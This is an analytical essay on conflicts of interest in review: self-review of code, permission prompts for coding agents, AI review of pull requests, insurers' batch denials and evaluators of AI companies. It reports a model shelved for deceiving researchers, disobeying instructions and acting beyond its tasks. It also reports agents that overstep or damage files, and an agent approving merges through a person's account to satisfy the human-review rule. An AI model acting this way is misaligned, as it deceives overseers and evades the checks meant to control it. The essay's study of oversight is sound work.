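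In Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, Humphrey reported that 810 developers introduced 4.64 defects per hour of coding and removed 6.04 per hour of reviewing their own code. At those rates, an hour of coding needs about 46 minutes of review, and probably more in practice, since the last few bugs are harder to find. Humphrey wrote that developers often spend hours on a piece of code and then look it over for only 10 or 15 minutes. Many also agreed that other people introduce a lot of defects but didn't believe that they did too until they saw their own records.

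Vallespir and Nichols (2016), in *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost*, examined the last three exercises of a Personal Software Process (PSP) course. On average, 80 developers caught 62% of their recorded coding defects by reviewing their own code before compiling or testing it. They found the other 38% when they compiled or tested the code, but tests miss bugs too. If the tests found only half of the bugs that reached them, the reviews caught about 51% of all coding defects.

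These developers followed a strict routine in which each went through all the code once for every item on a checklist based on their own past mistakes. Vallespir and Nichols advise authors to wait between an hour and a day before starting, because someone who has just written the code tends to see what they meant to write. They also recommend reading a printout at no more than 200 lines an hour.

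The course also gave authors a reason to find their own bugs. A coding defect took an average of 1.9 minutes to fix when the author found it in review, and 14.4 minutes to find and fix when it surfaced in testing. Some of the difference may be because the bugs that survived review were harder, but an author who skimmed the review mostly made more work for themselves. An author who approves a change at a deadline, though, may leave the bugs for someone else. The course figures are therefore evidence of how well authors can review their own code, but not strong evidence of how well they do it when they gain from approving it. The exercises were also small enough to finish in an afternoon, and the developers recorded their own defects.

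Working programmers do less well. The Software Engineering Institute (2018) published data from 35 projects at three organizations, where programmers reviewed their own code before colleagues inspected it. The table shows what share of the remaining defects each step removed.

| Type of software | Author's own review | Colleagues' inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Avionics | 14% | 68% |
| Business intelligence | 25% | 65% |
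| Design automation | 25% | 32% |

The authors went first and presumably removed the easiest bugs, which makes the colleagues' results more impressive. But colleagues also spent more time on each line, about three times as much as authors at the avionics organization and five times as much at the business intelligence one. A fresh reader may see more than the author, but the extra time probably explains part of the gap. In the business intelligence projects, colleagues found more where authors had found more, so both results may depend on the skill of the team or the kind of bug.

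An author's review is still worth doing first. At the business intelligence organization's rates, and ignoring what other checks catch in between, an author would find 25 of 100 bugs and colleagues would find about 49 of the other 75, leaving about 26. If colleagues reviewed the code without the author's review and still caught 65%, 35 bugs would remain.

### Hiding the author's name

Hiding the author's name might help if reviewers go easy on friends or on people who review their code in return. Murphy-Hill and colleagues tested anonymous review at Google in 2019, although their main concern was bias related to traits such as gender and race. They built a browser extension that removed the author's name from the review tool and from emails about the change, then randomly assigned volunteers to use it or to review as usual. In total, 300 engineers reported on 5,217 anonymous reviews, and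 95 engineers in the control group reported on 1,935 ordinary ones.

After each ordinary review with the author's name hidden, the reviewer tried to guess who the author was. They were right 77% of the time, unsure 21% and wrong 2%. Most recognized the author from the part of the code or the kind of change, and others had already talked to the author about the change. Reviewers could also click a button to reveal the name, but fewer than 1% of reports recorded this.

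Google also has "readability" reviews, which check whether code follows its style and recommended practices. Software assigns each review at random to someone from a pool of certified reviewers, which can include hundreds of people for a popular programming language. In these reviews, reviewers correctly guessed the author only about 5% of the time. Random assignment therefore made authors much harder to identify than hiding their names did within a team.

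Anonymity had no clear effect on review speed. The time spent on each review rose from 3.5 to 4.4 minutes in the anonymous group and from 4.1 to 4.5 minutes in the control group, and after adjustments the difference between the groups was not significant. Both groups may have slowed down because they knew they were in a study. But 36% of reviewers said afterward that anonymity had slowed them down, while 5% said it had sped them up.

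The researchers measured quality by whether Google later had to undo the change. Changes that the anonymous group reviewed during the experiment were about as likely to need undoing as those it reviewed in the two weeks before or after. In the control group, the odds rose by 1% to 2% during the experiment. This measure is crude, though, because developers fix most bugs with another change.

The experiment is weak evidence about favors between colleagues, because reviewers usually knew whose code they were reading. It is even weaker evidence about shared deadlines, because a reviewer who needs a feature by Friday gains from approving it whether or not they know who wrote it.

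### Gain or haste

Little direct evidence shows that code reviewers approve bad changes because they gain from approval. McIntosh, Krutauz and their colleagues recorded who approved changes and how quickly, but not whether the reviewer needed the change. Haste often accompanies gain and is easier to measure, because review tools keep timestamps. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) reports that reviewers with longer queues let more bugs through. A long queue gives a reviewer more reason to approve but also less time for each change, so this finding can't separate the effect of gain from the effect of haste.

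Reviewers also miss some problems because they are inconsistent. In *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, Cate (2026), a former engineering manager, used AI models to audit about 500 pull requests from one team. Of these, 92% had exactly one reviewer and 6% had none. The typical reviewer raised about 20% of the problems the audit found. In 65 cases, a reviewer objected to a problem in one pull request and let the same problem through in another. Cate's impression was that reviewers often missed problems in changes that were not the main point of the pull request, which sounds more like inattention than favoritism.

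Many of those misses may not have mattered. Of 345 unflagged problems that the models could trace, 20 were in lines that a later bug fix or reversal changed. About 17 would be expected if those lines were changed in this way as often as other new code in the same pull requests. The follow-up lasted six weeks at most and would not have caught harms that take longer to appear, such as code that is hard to change. But if missed problems do little harm, even a disinterested reviewer should approve readily, so a quick approval is not proof of bias.

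Researchers could separate the effect of gaining from approval from the effect of haste by planting bugs in some changes and randomly assigning each change to reviewers who need it for a deadline or to reviewers who don't. Both groups would need equal time and equal knowledge of the code. Asking reviewers to list the bugs they noticed would show whether the deadline made them notice fewer bugs or made them more willing to approve changes despite the bugs they noticed.

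### Rules against approving one's own work

The simplest rule is that authors can't approve their own changes, and review tools can enforce it by ignoring the author's score. A two-person rule requires at least one other person to approve each change. Separation of duties, which is also used in accounting, goes further by giving different people different powers. For example, the programmer who writes a change to a payment system might not be allowed to install it on the live system.

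These rules make it harder for one person to slip in a harmful change, and they give someone else a chance to catch honest mistakes. However, software can check only that a second person clicked "approve". A reviewer who approves a 400-line change after two minutes has read it at 12,000 lines an hour, 60 times the PSP's upper limit, but the change still satisfies the rule. Two programmers can also approve each other's work all year with little scrutiny. Every change is then recorded as independently approved, even though each programmer depends on the other's goodwill.

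Letting authors choose their reviewers makes this easier, as it did for factories in Gujarat that chose their pollution auditors. Random assignment, as in Google's readability reviews, would make it hard to trade favors. But it would also send changes to people who know the code less well, and the 2021 literature review found that bugs are more likely to get through when reviewers are unfamiliar with a project. A team could keep a knowledgeable teammate as the first reviewer and add a second from outside for risky changes.

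A project could use back-checks to test whether approvals reflect careful review. Someone from another team would review a random sample of merged changes without seeing the first reviewer's comments, and the project would compare the problems each found. It could also look for pairs of people who regularly approve each other's long changes within minutes. Timestamps alone are not enough to show careful review, because a reviewer who knows they are being checked can leave the page open for an hour before clicking "approve".

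## People approving the work of AI tools they rely on

An AI coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands on its own to complete a programming task. A programmer who asks one for a new feature also has to judge the result. The programmer often gets credit for code the agent wrote, and may have promised the feature by Friday. Approving the code finishes the task, while rejecting it means writing new instructions and reading another version. The employer also gains from approval. If a company buys an AI tool so that ten people can do the work of fifteen, every careful rejection reduces the saving, and a manager who sets quotas on that basis puts pressure on reviewers to approve.

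People also approve AI work quickly for reasons other than gain. *Automation bias* is the tendency to trust a machine's output more than its record justifies. In the decision model, a reviewer with this bias keeps an honest threshold but underestimates p, the chance that the work is bad. A tired reviewer instead takes in less of the evidence and becomes worse at telling good work from bad. Gain, automation bias and fatigue all lead to the same click on "approve". Fatigue also increases the gain from approving, because the effort saved is worth more to someone who is tired.

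### Permission prompts

Coding agents can do damage, such as deleting files, before anyone reads their code, so many ask the user's permission before running certain commands. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI company Anthropic, reports that users of its coding agent Claude Code accepted 93% of these prompts, while Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the figure as 97%. Both articles promote an alternative to the prompts, so Anthropic has a stake in showing that the prompts work badly.

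A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are lenient, because most commands are harmless. OpenAI uses a second AI agent to review the riskier actions of Codex, its rival to Claude Code. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests, a higher share than Claude Code's users approve. But it rejected 90% of test cases in which an agent went too far in pursuing a task.

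A better test is to plant a dangerous command and see whether people notice it. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Testers rejected it only 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's auto mode, in which an AI classifier approves or blocks each action in the user's place, blocked 89% of the same commands.

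The testers missed about 86% of the dangerous commands, even though they were not working on their own projects and had no feature to ship. People can therefore be very lenient without a personal stake in the work. Gain could still have played a part, because approving the prompt let a tester get on with the session, and the command could not harm anything they owned. A reviewer who bears none of the loss may approve almost anything to save a little effort. Real users have more to gain from finishing and more to lose from a wiped disk, so they could do better or worse than the testers.

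Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like fatigue or habit, since the gain from each approval presumably stayed much the same. Whether the testers also became worse at spotting danger depends on how often they rejected harmless commands, which Anthropic did not report. If they rejected 3% of harmless commands throughout, the rate at which ordinary users reject prompts, d′ fell from about 0.9 to 0.2, and they could barely tell dangerous commands from safe ones. If that rate instead fell from 3% to 0.5%, d′ did not change and the testers had only become more willing to approve.

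Claude Code's users accept nearly every command but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. They want the task finished in both cases, so that wish alone can't explain why they accept so many commands. A plan is easier to understand than a command, and rejecting a poor one can save hours of work later, so even someone in a hurry has a reason to read it.

Even a careful user can learn very little from some prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt was unclear about what the command would do; some cases fell into both groups. A request to run a setup script, for instance, looks routine but lets the agent execute whatever the script contains.

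Knowing about the risks does not seem to make people more careful. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or concerning practices did this more often than those who didn't, perhaps because heavy users hear of more incidents and face more approval prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. Only the last of these is a gain from approving, and a log of clicks can't show which one was the cause.

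Anthropic and OpenAI now offer an AI reviewer that answers most of these requests. Anthropic's classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue it into approving. In an early test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions where an agent overstepped. Anthropic acknowledged that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who checks every command carefully.

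### Changes merged by the person who requested them

Approving an agent's finished pull request is a larger decision than approving a single command, and the person who requested the work has more to gain from approving it. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, compared 33,596 agent-written pull requests on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, with 6,618 written by people. Of the pull requests that were merged, submitters had merged 77.5% of the agent-written ones themselves, compared with 57.6% of the human-written ones. Some agents submit code through their user's account, so the listed submitter is the person who requested the work. However, a one-person project may have nobody else to review the code, and a merge record doesn't show who read it beforehand.

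Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that 40.1% of agent-written pull requests were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent, while the comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. This comparison treats the developer as the author. If the developer instead counts as an independent reviewer, because the agent wrote the code, the result reverses and agent-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones. Both views are partly right, because the developer gains from approval much as an author does but is new to the code, as an independent reviewer would be.

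Studies also differ on whether review of agents' code is getting weaker. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, the share of merged agent-written changes that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the human baseline of about 14% by early 2026. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 reviewers through 11,429 reviews and found that as they gained experience with agents' code, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period, so these reviewers were not just becoming more lenient in general. The two findings are compatible if more agent-written changes now get a review but experienced reviewers give each one less scrutiny.

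A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), adjusted for the calendar date and the size of each change and still found that approval rose with experience. This makes it less likely that reviewers were only responding to better AI models. But reviewers may have learned which tasks to give an agent and how to word the instructions, in which case more of the code deserved approval. A study would need to count the defects in approved code to tell deserved approvals from careless ones.

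People reject some of the work agents produce. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), projects accepted 83.8% of agent-written pull requests and 91.0% of human-written ones. Reviewers may still have been too lenient if the agents' code was worse by more than that difference. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) inspected 364 merged agent-written changes and found that 79% had no cycle of feedback and no edits by reviewers. This could mean that the code was good or that nobody reviewed it carefully.

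When GitHub released its Copilot coding agent in 2025, it did not let the person who asked the agent for a change give the required approval. But GitHub can now also count an AI reviewer's approval toward the required number. Anthropic's training guide *AI in the PR review loop* advises projects to require approval from a human responsible for the part of the code being changed.

GitHub enforces review rules on accounts, and an AI agent can use a person's account. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes this happening at Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji is the technical lead. The company was preparing for a security audit and required someone other than the author to approve each change. From October 3 to 16, all 263 merges into the main codebase, excluding those by automated update tools, formally met this rule. In 71 of them, though, the only approval came from an AI agent working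 through Manji's account. Manji had made the decision for some of these approvals and left it to the agent for others, but nobody recorded which. The approvals kept the work moving and gave the company evidence to show its auditor.

### The Claude Code team's review process

Anthropic's own programmers now rely more openly on AI review. When Anthropic launched a review product for Claude Code, its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* described approving a pull request as "still a human call". By October 2026, some changes to Claude Code itself needed no human approval. Wang (2026) explains the process in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, written with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt. Anthropic sells both the agent and review tools, so it gains if other companies find the account persuasive. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* that the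 company launched another set of review agents in November.

Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code's code. Before a change becomes a pull request, Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reviews the change without seeing the conversation in which the first agent wrote it. Once the pull request is open, several agents look for bugs in parallel, others vote on whether each reported bug is real, and a separate review looks for security problems. A failed test or an unresolved finding from either review blocks the merge. A classifier then estimates the change's risk and sets the number of human approvers at zero, one or two, though changes to some parts of the code always need human approval. After a final round of tests, Anthropic releases the change to its employees and then gradually to customers. The team can quickly switch it off or undo it.

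The team's goal is for most pull requests to merge with at most one human involved, who can be the author, without an increase in *reverts* (changes that the team later undoes) or incidents. An author who is the only human involved clearly gains from approving the change. The automated checks limit the effect of this incentive, because their results don't depend on how much the author wants to ship. But if the agents don't report a fault, the only person who could still catch it before the merge may be the one who most wants the change. Whether Claude is more likely to overlook mistakes made by Claude is a separate question.

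The team also tests its AI reviewers, according to *Claude Reviewing Claude*, an outside developer's critique (paddo, 2026). It turns each past incident into a test case and keeps a change to the reviewer only if the change improves the score. An agent's approval never counts as a person's. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton adds that people at Anthropic recheck a sample of automated approvals, weighted toward riskier changes. These rechecks resemble the back-checks in Gujarat, except that the company checks itself. Clinton also says that teams may sign off on the security review of their own project if Claude rates the launch as low risk.

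### What reverts reveal about missed defects

From June to September 2026, the number of merged changes to Claude Code more than doubled, while the share the team had to revert fell by over 40%. This is good evidence that the new process did not cause a large increase in obvious failures. It is weaker evidence that review improved, because the share of bad merged changes depends on the quality of both the code and the review.

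Suppose in June agents propose 1,000 changes and 100 are bad. Reviewers approve all 900 good ones and miss 20% of the bad ones, so 20 of the 920 merged changes are bad, or 2.2%. By September, a better model proposes 2,000 changes and again 100 are bad, but reviewers have become careless and miss 25% of them. Now 25 of the 1,925 merged changes are bad, or 1.3%. If the team reverts every bad change it merged, merges have more than doubled and the share of merges reverted has fallen by 40%, even though reviewers have become worse at catching bad changes and more of them have reached the product.

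Counting reverts misses the many bugs that programmers fix with another change, as it did in Google's experiment with anonymous review. The Claude Code team can also turn off a faulty feature without reverting its code. A security hole may go unnoticed for a year, but problems in changes from late September had only a few weeks to surface before the team published its figures in mid-October. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) instead counts follow-up fixes to agents' code and compares them with fixes to human-written code, which should catch more of the ordinary bugs. Incident counts include some serious failures that reverts miss, but only when someone notices the failure and traces it to a change. The most direct way to measure missed defects would be to plant bugs in a sample of changes and remove them before release, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands.

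Other companies report worse results. *Agentic Code Review*, a newsletter by Osmani, cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. As teams went from low to high AI adoption, the ratio of incidents to pull requests rose by 242.7%. Teams that adopted AI heavily may have changed in other ways too, and the data date from March, when the models were weaker. Still, the contrast suggests that the Claude Code team's results may not carry over to teams without its tests and quick rollback.

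Many teams can't make this comparison because they don't count the defects that reach customers. The technology publication LeadDev surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe in 2026, 325 of whom finished the survey. Only 22% of respondents said their organizations tracked these defects, while 30% said theirs tracked how much AI they used (Kerner 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). In the same survey, 47% said their organizations relied on AI agents to review code that those agents had written. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and so benefits if companies think their reviewers are overloaded.

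In the same survey, 82% said developers manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it. When asked how well they understood that code, 58% said they grasped its intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed tests. A person can sincerely report reviewing a change without understanding it well enough to find a bug. The answers don't show whether people approved such code because they wanted it finished or because they had no time to read it. In the survey, 45% considered review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software.

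### Doctors who sign off insurers' denials

In health insurance, the employer's gain can be easier to see than the reviewer's. US insurers use software to pick out claims they may not have to pay, but a doctor often has to make the final decision when the reason for refusing is medical. In 2023, the news organization ProPublica described PxDx, a system the insurer Cigna used to find tests and treatments that did not match the diagnoses it accepted for them. Cigna's doctors could then deny these claims in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

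Here the doctors were reviewing proposed denials, so missing an error meant refusing a valid claim. Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors could not have been checking whether each denial was correct. Signing saved them time, but Cigna, which had designed the procedure, saved the cost of the claims. Cigna said that PxDx was simple sorting software rather than AI, that it helped doctors get paid faster, and that it did not stop anyone from getting care because the patients had already been treated.

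Patients sued Cigna in 2023. Others sued UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, over a program called nH Predict, which estimates how long an older patient will need care after leaving the hospital. They alleged that over 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. UnitedHealth said that the program only guides its staff and does not make coverage decisions. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 90% figure is not an estimate of how many denials were wrong overall. But an insurer can't assume that a denial was correct because the patient didn't appeal. Similarly, a software team can't assume that a change was sound because nobody reverted it.

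In early 2025, federal judges dismissed parts of both lawsuits and let other parts go ahead, including a claim that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts with patients. The judges were deciding only whether the patients had a case to argue, so they left open whether the denials were wrong and whether doctors had signed them to save money, to save time or because they trusted the software.

### How much of the leniency comes from gain

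Experiments show that people check less when they expect the machine to be right. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), the economist Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each, gave some of them recommendations from an AI system, and randomly varied how good the system was. Recruiters with the better AI judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse one. They also spent less time on each résumé and were more likely to accept the AI's recommendation automatically. AI has improved a lot since then, but that may make the problem worse, because it is harder to stay alert for an error that turns up once in a thousand cases than for one that turns up once in ten.

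Checking less can be reasonable. If a check takes 20 minutes and a missed error leads to three hours of extra work, checking saves time on average only when more than one output in nine is wrong. Below that rate, the time saved by skipping checks does not count as a gain from approving the work. Checking less becomes a problem when someone else bears most of the consequences of an error, or when the reviewer overestimates how good the AI is.

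Holding people accountable for mistakes can help. In experiments from 2000 by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people did simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. People held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions were less prone to automation bias. This tested a larger penalty for being wrong, not a larger reward for agreeing with the machine. Neither experiment varied how much people gained by approving, so we can't tell from them how much more lenient such a gain would make reviewers.

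The benefit of finishing the work is probably a minor reason people miss dangers in permission prompts, because testers with no project of their own missed most of them. Habit, fatigue and unclear prompts explain more. The benefit probably matters more for pull requests, since the requester wants the code and rejecting it takes much more effort than rejecting a single command. The evidence on pull requests is only correlational, and most of it doesn't measure defects.

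Gaining from approval may affect how much review takes place more than it affects the verdicts of people who look carefully. Users who want fewer interruptions tell their agents to stop asking for approval, and an insurer that wants cheaper reviews lets its doctors sign in batches. Telling reviewers to be more impartial would achieve little in such cases. It would make more sense to change the consequences for the people who decide how much to check. CodeRabbit says it does this with its own engineers. Most of its low-risk changes ship without human review, but the company tracks the defects each engineer introduces. Engineers who ship risky changes without asking for a review must have a person check their changes until their record improves.

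## AI companies testing their own models, and the evaluators who depend on them

Before an AI company releases a model, its own staff test whether the model is safe enough to sell, and the company gains when the model passes. The company may also invite an outside organization to run tests or check its conclusions. These outside evaluators need the company's permission to study the model, and may also hope the company will fund or hire them.

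### The company's own tests

An AI company that tests its own model gains from approving it, because a release brings in revenue and helps the company keep up with competitors. Its testers often own shares in the company and are judging their colleagues' work. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) names this conflict of interest as a key challenge in deciding who should develop the tests. Another challenge is that good tests require skill and information, which the company's staff are more likely to have because they know how the model was built.

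Impartial testers can still pass a dangerous model if they make the same mistakes as the people who trained it. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report scores on tests of their models' behavior, but that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

The testers also may not make the final decision. If they estimate the chance of serious harm and executives decide what chance is acceptable, the executives can accept too much risk even if every tester is honest. Removing the testers' shares would not prevent this.

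Internal tests sometimes stop a release. OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on September 28 it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that the model had disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. The model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help, so OpenAI probably gave up something valuable by shelving it.

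OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is good evidence that its internal review can block a product the company wants to sell, but weak evidence about how strict the review is. If the testers had put the chance of serious harm at 60%, for example, shelving the model would show only that OpenAI's threshold for shelving it was below 60%. The threshold could have been 50% or 5%.

The faults also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to hold the model back, since few customers want an agent that lies to them and exceeds its instructions. OpenAI had also launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, which made waiting less expensive. A model that works well for paying customers but could help a few of them do serious damage would be a harder test.

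Outsiders also can't learn about missed defects from a refusal. To estimate those, they would need to know what the company's tests found in the models it did release, and which of those models later caused harm.

### Evaluators who need the company's access

*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid questions about the evaluation field's independence and the state of its science.

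METR, one of these evaluators, is a nonprofit funded by donations. AI companies give it free access to their models, and its policy is to disclose any conflicts of interest it can't remove. The companies don't pay METR, so they can't threaten to withhold a fee, but they can still decide how much it sees and whether to invite it back. Because METR's purpose is to evaluate the most advanced models, losing access could be as serious for it as losing a client is for an accounting firm.

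The evaluator may also depend on the company for most of its evidence. In September 2026, METR (2026) published a summary of its preliminary assessment of how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. Anthropic did not pay for the work, but it supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made an employee available for an interview. METR ran a small number of its own tests during ten business days of access. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic had a chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text.

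METR has since gained much deeper access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. The following month, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and METR had the right to say that material had been redacted and whether the findings depended on it.

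METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it redacted the information because it could help other AI developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on evidence they can't see. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, which leaves room for motivated reasoning.

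METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic after reviewing the part of the company's risk report about automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator that depends on a company for access can evidently still criticize it. But METR accepted the company's main conclusion, so the case does not show what either side would do if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to release.

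### What the AI Evaluator Forum requires

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of evaluation organizations. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, says on its *Governance* page that it founded and chairs the Forum. In December 2025, the Forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent outside evaluations. Its open letter of September 2026, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, sets out broader conditions for evaluators who work inside AI companies and gives AEF-1 as one example of how to put such conditions into practice. The Forum's members would gain more access, and probably more funding, if companies followed the letter.

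The letter's signatories want evaluators to refuse any reward that depends on their findings, much as accountants may not charge contingent fees. They also want funding arrangements that make evaluators confident they will stay funded after an unflattering report, which a ban on contingent fees alone would not do.

The letter rules out evaluators that a frontier AI company owns or governs, or that do other significant business with one. AEF-1 requires that the company whose system is being evaluated "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Evaluators must also disclose any shares that the company's competitors hold in them.

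AEF-1's employment question is whether anyone working on the evaluation works for the company or a direct competitor at the same time. A general clause requires evaluators to clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. The letter also calls for openness about methods, findings, access and the terms of the work. It lets companies temporarily redact material to protect certain interests, including intellectual property and public safety. Anthropic's reason for its redactions could fall under intellectual property, so readers might temporarily lack most of the important evidence even when an evaluation meets these conditions.

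### Conflicts the checklist can miss

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argued that many of the Forum's members have close ties to the AI industry through their staff and donors. People involved in the project responded by pointing to the AEF-1 standard. Bak-Coleman then reviewed the standard in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) and found several gaps.

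First, AEF-1 asks only about simultaneous employment, so someone who left the company last month or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman gives the example of an evaluator on METR's Anthropic assessment who was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The claim links to METR's own disclosures, so METR appears to have told readers more than the checklist question required. Another METR contributor was credited on a report that covered OpenAI after recently leaving the company, and Bak-Coleman notes that the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention this.

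A longer time window would be easy to add. The scientific journal PNAS treats interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper as relevant. Because the rule only requires disclosure, evaluation groups could adopt it without excluding everyone who has worked at an AI company and possibly losing expertise they need. A pending job offer is more serious than an old job because the evaluator can still lose the offer by writing a critical report. Asking the evaluator to step aside would remove that incentive, whereas disclosure would only warn readers about it.

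Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 requires disclosure of a competitor's stake but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling the evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, in April 2025, and Goodfire became an assessor for OpenAI in November 2026. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A tie to a competitor would tend to make an evaluator harsher, as when a scientist reviews a rival's paper. On clinical guideline panels run by two US heart associations, members with ties to a competing product can discuss the affected recommendations but can't vote on them.

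Other gaps involve relatives and donors. Bak-Coleman invents an example in which the founder of an AI company gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluation group with money from their father's charity. The siblings have also asked their father to invest in the company. The sister then offers her brother a far better-paid job while he is evaluating the company. Bak-Coleman argues that no specific question on AEF-1's checklist would catch any of this. The general clause on potential conflicts might, but it lets evaluators decide what counts as a conflict, and people are poor judges of their own bias.

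Donors' influence on an evaluator is harder to predict. A donor who owns shares in an AI company gains when the company's models pass. But according to Bak-Coleman, many of the Forum's members grew with the help of donations aimed at reducing existential risks from AI. A donor who worries about those risks might prefer alarming findings. Disclosing donors' stakes would at least help readers judge that influence.

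The brother in the example also worries that the company will not invite him back if his report is critical. A better checklist can't remove this incentive, because the company controls access. The Forum's letter calls for protection against retaliation, but the specific protections it names cover only lawsuits and loss of funding. They would not stop a company from quietly choosing a different evaluator the next year. An agreement that guaranteed access for several years, whatever the findings, would be closer to the fixed terms that reformers want for company auditors.

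The Forum does not appear to have answered Bak-Coleman's second essay, published on December 3. In its letter, however, the Forum concedes that the list of conditions is incomplete and that "far more work will be necessary".

### The auditors due by December 31

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on AI safety. On December 3 they accepted deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

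| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

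The companies have a deadline for hiring an auditor, but there is no deadline for the auditor to finish. Each company will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", according to White House wording quoted in a Reuters report, which The Jerusalem Post ran as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This wording suggests that the companies will choose and pay the auditors, as companies do for audits of their accounts. The deadlines don't specify the auditors' pay, how long they will serve or what they may publish. The board committees will review compliance, but the commitments don't give them the power to appoint and dismiss the auditor, a power that US law gives to the audit committees of listed companies.

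Anthropic's announcement linked its outside evaluators to the accord, so the company may count them toward its commitment. Besides METR, the announcement named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A consulting firm has more opportunities than a small nonprofit to do other business with an AI company, so the Forum's condition on commercial ties matters more for Accenture.

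An audit could also make matters worse if it reassures people without finding much. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people. For example, a company might cite a narrow audit in its defense after its model caused harm that the auditor never looked for.

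### How the arrangements compare with Gujarat's

The accord is more like the system Gujarat's pollution auditors worked under before the experiment than the one that made their reports more accurate.

| Feature | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, experiment | AI companies, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer | The factory | Researchers, at random | The AI company |
| Who pays | The factory | A central pool, at a flat rate at first | Apparently the company under the accord; donors in METR's case |
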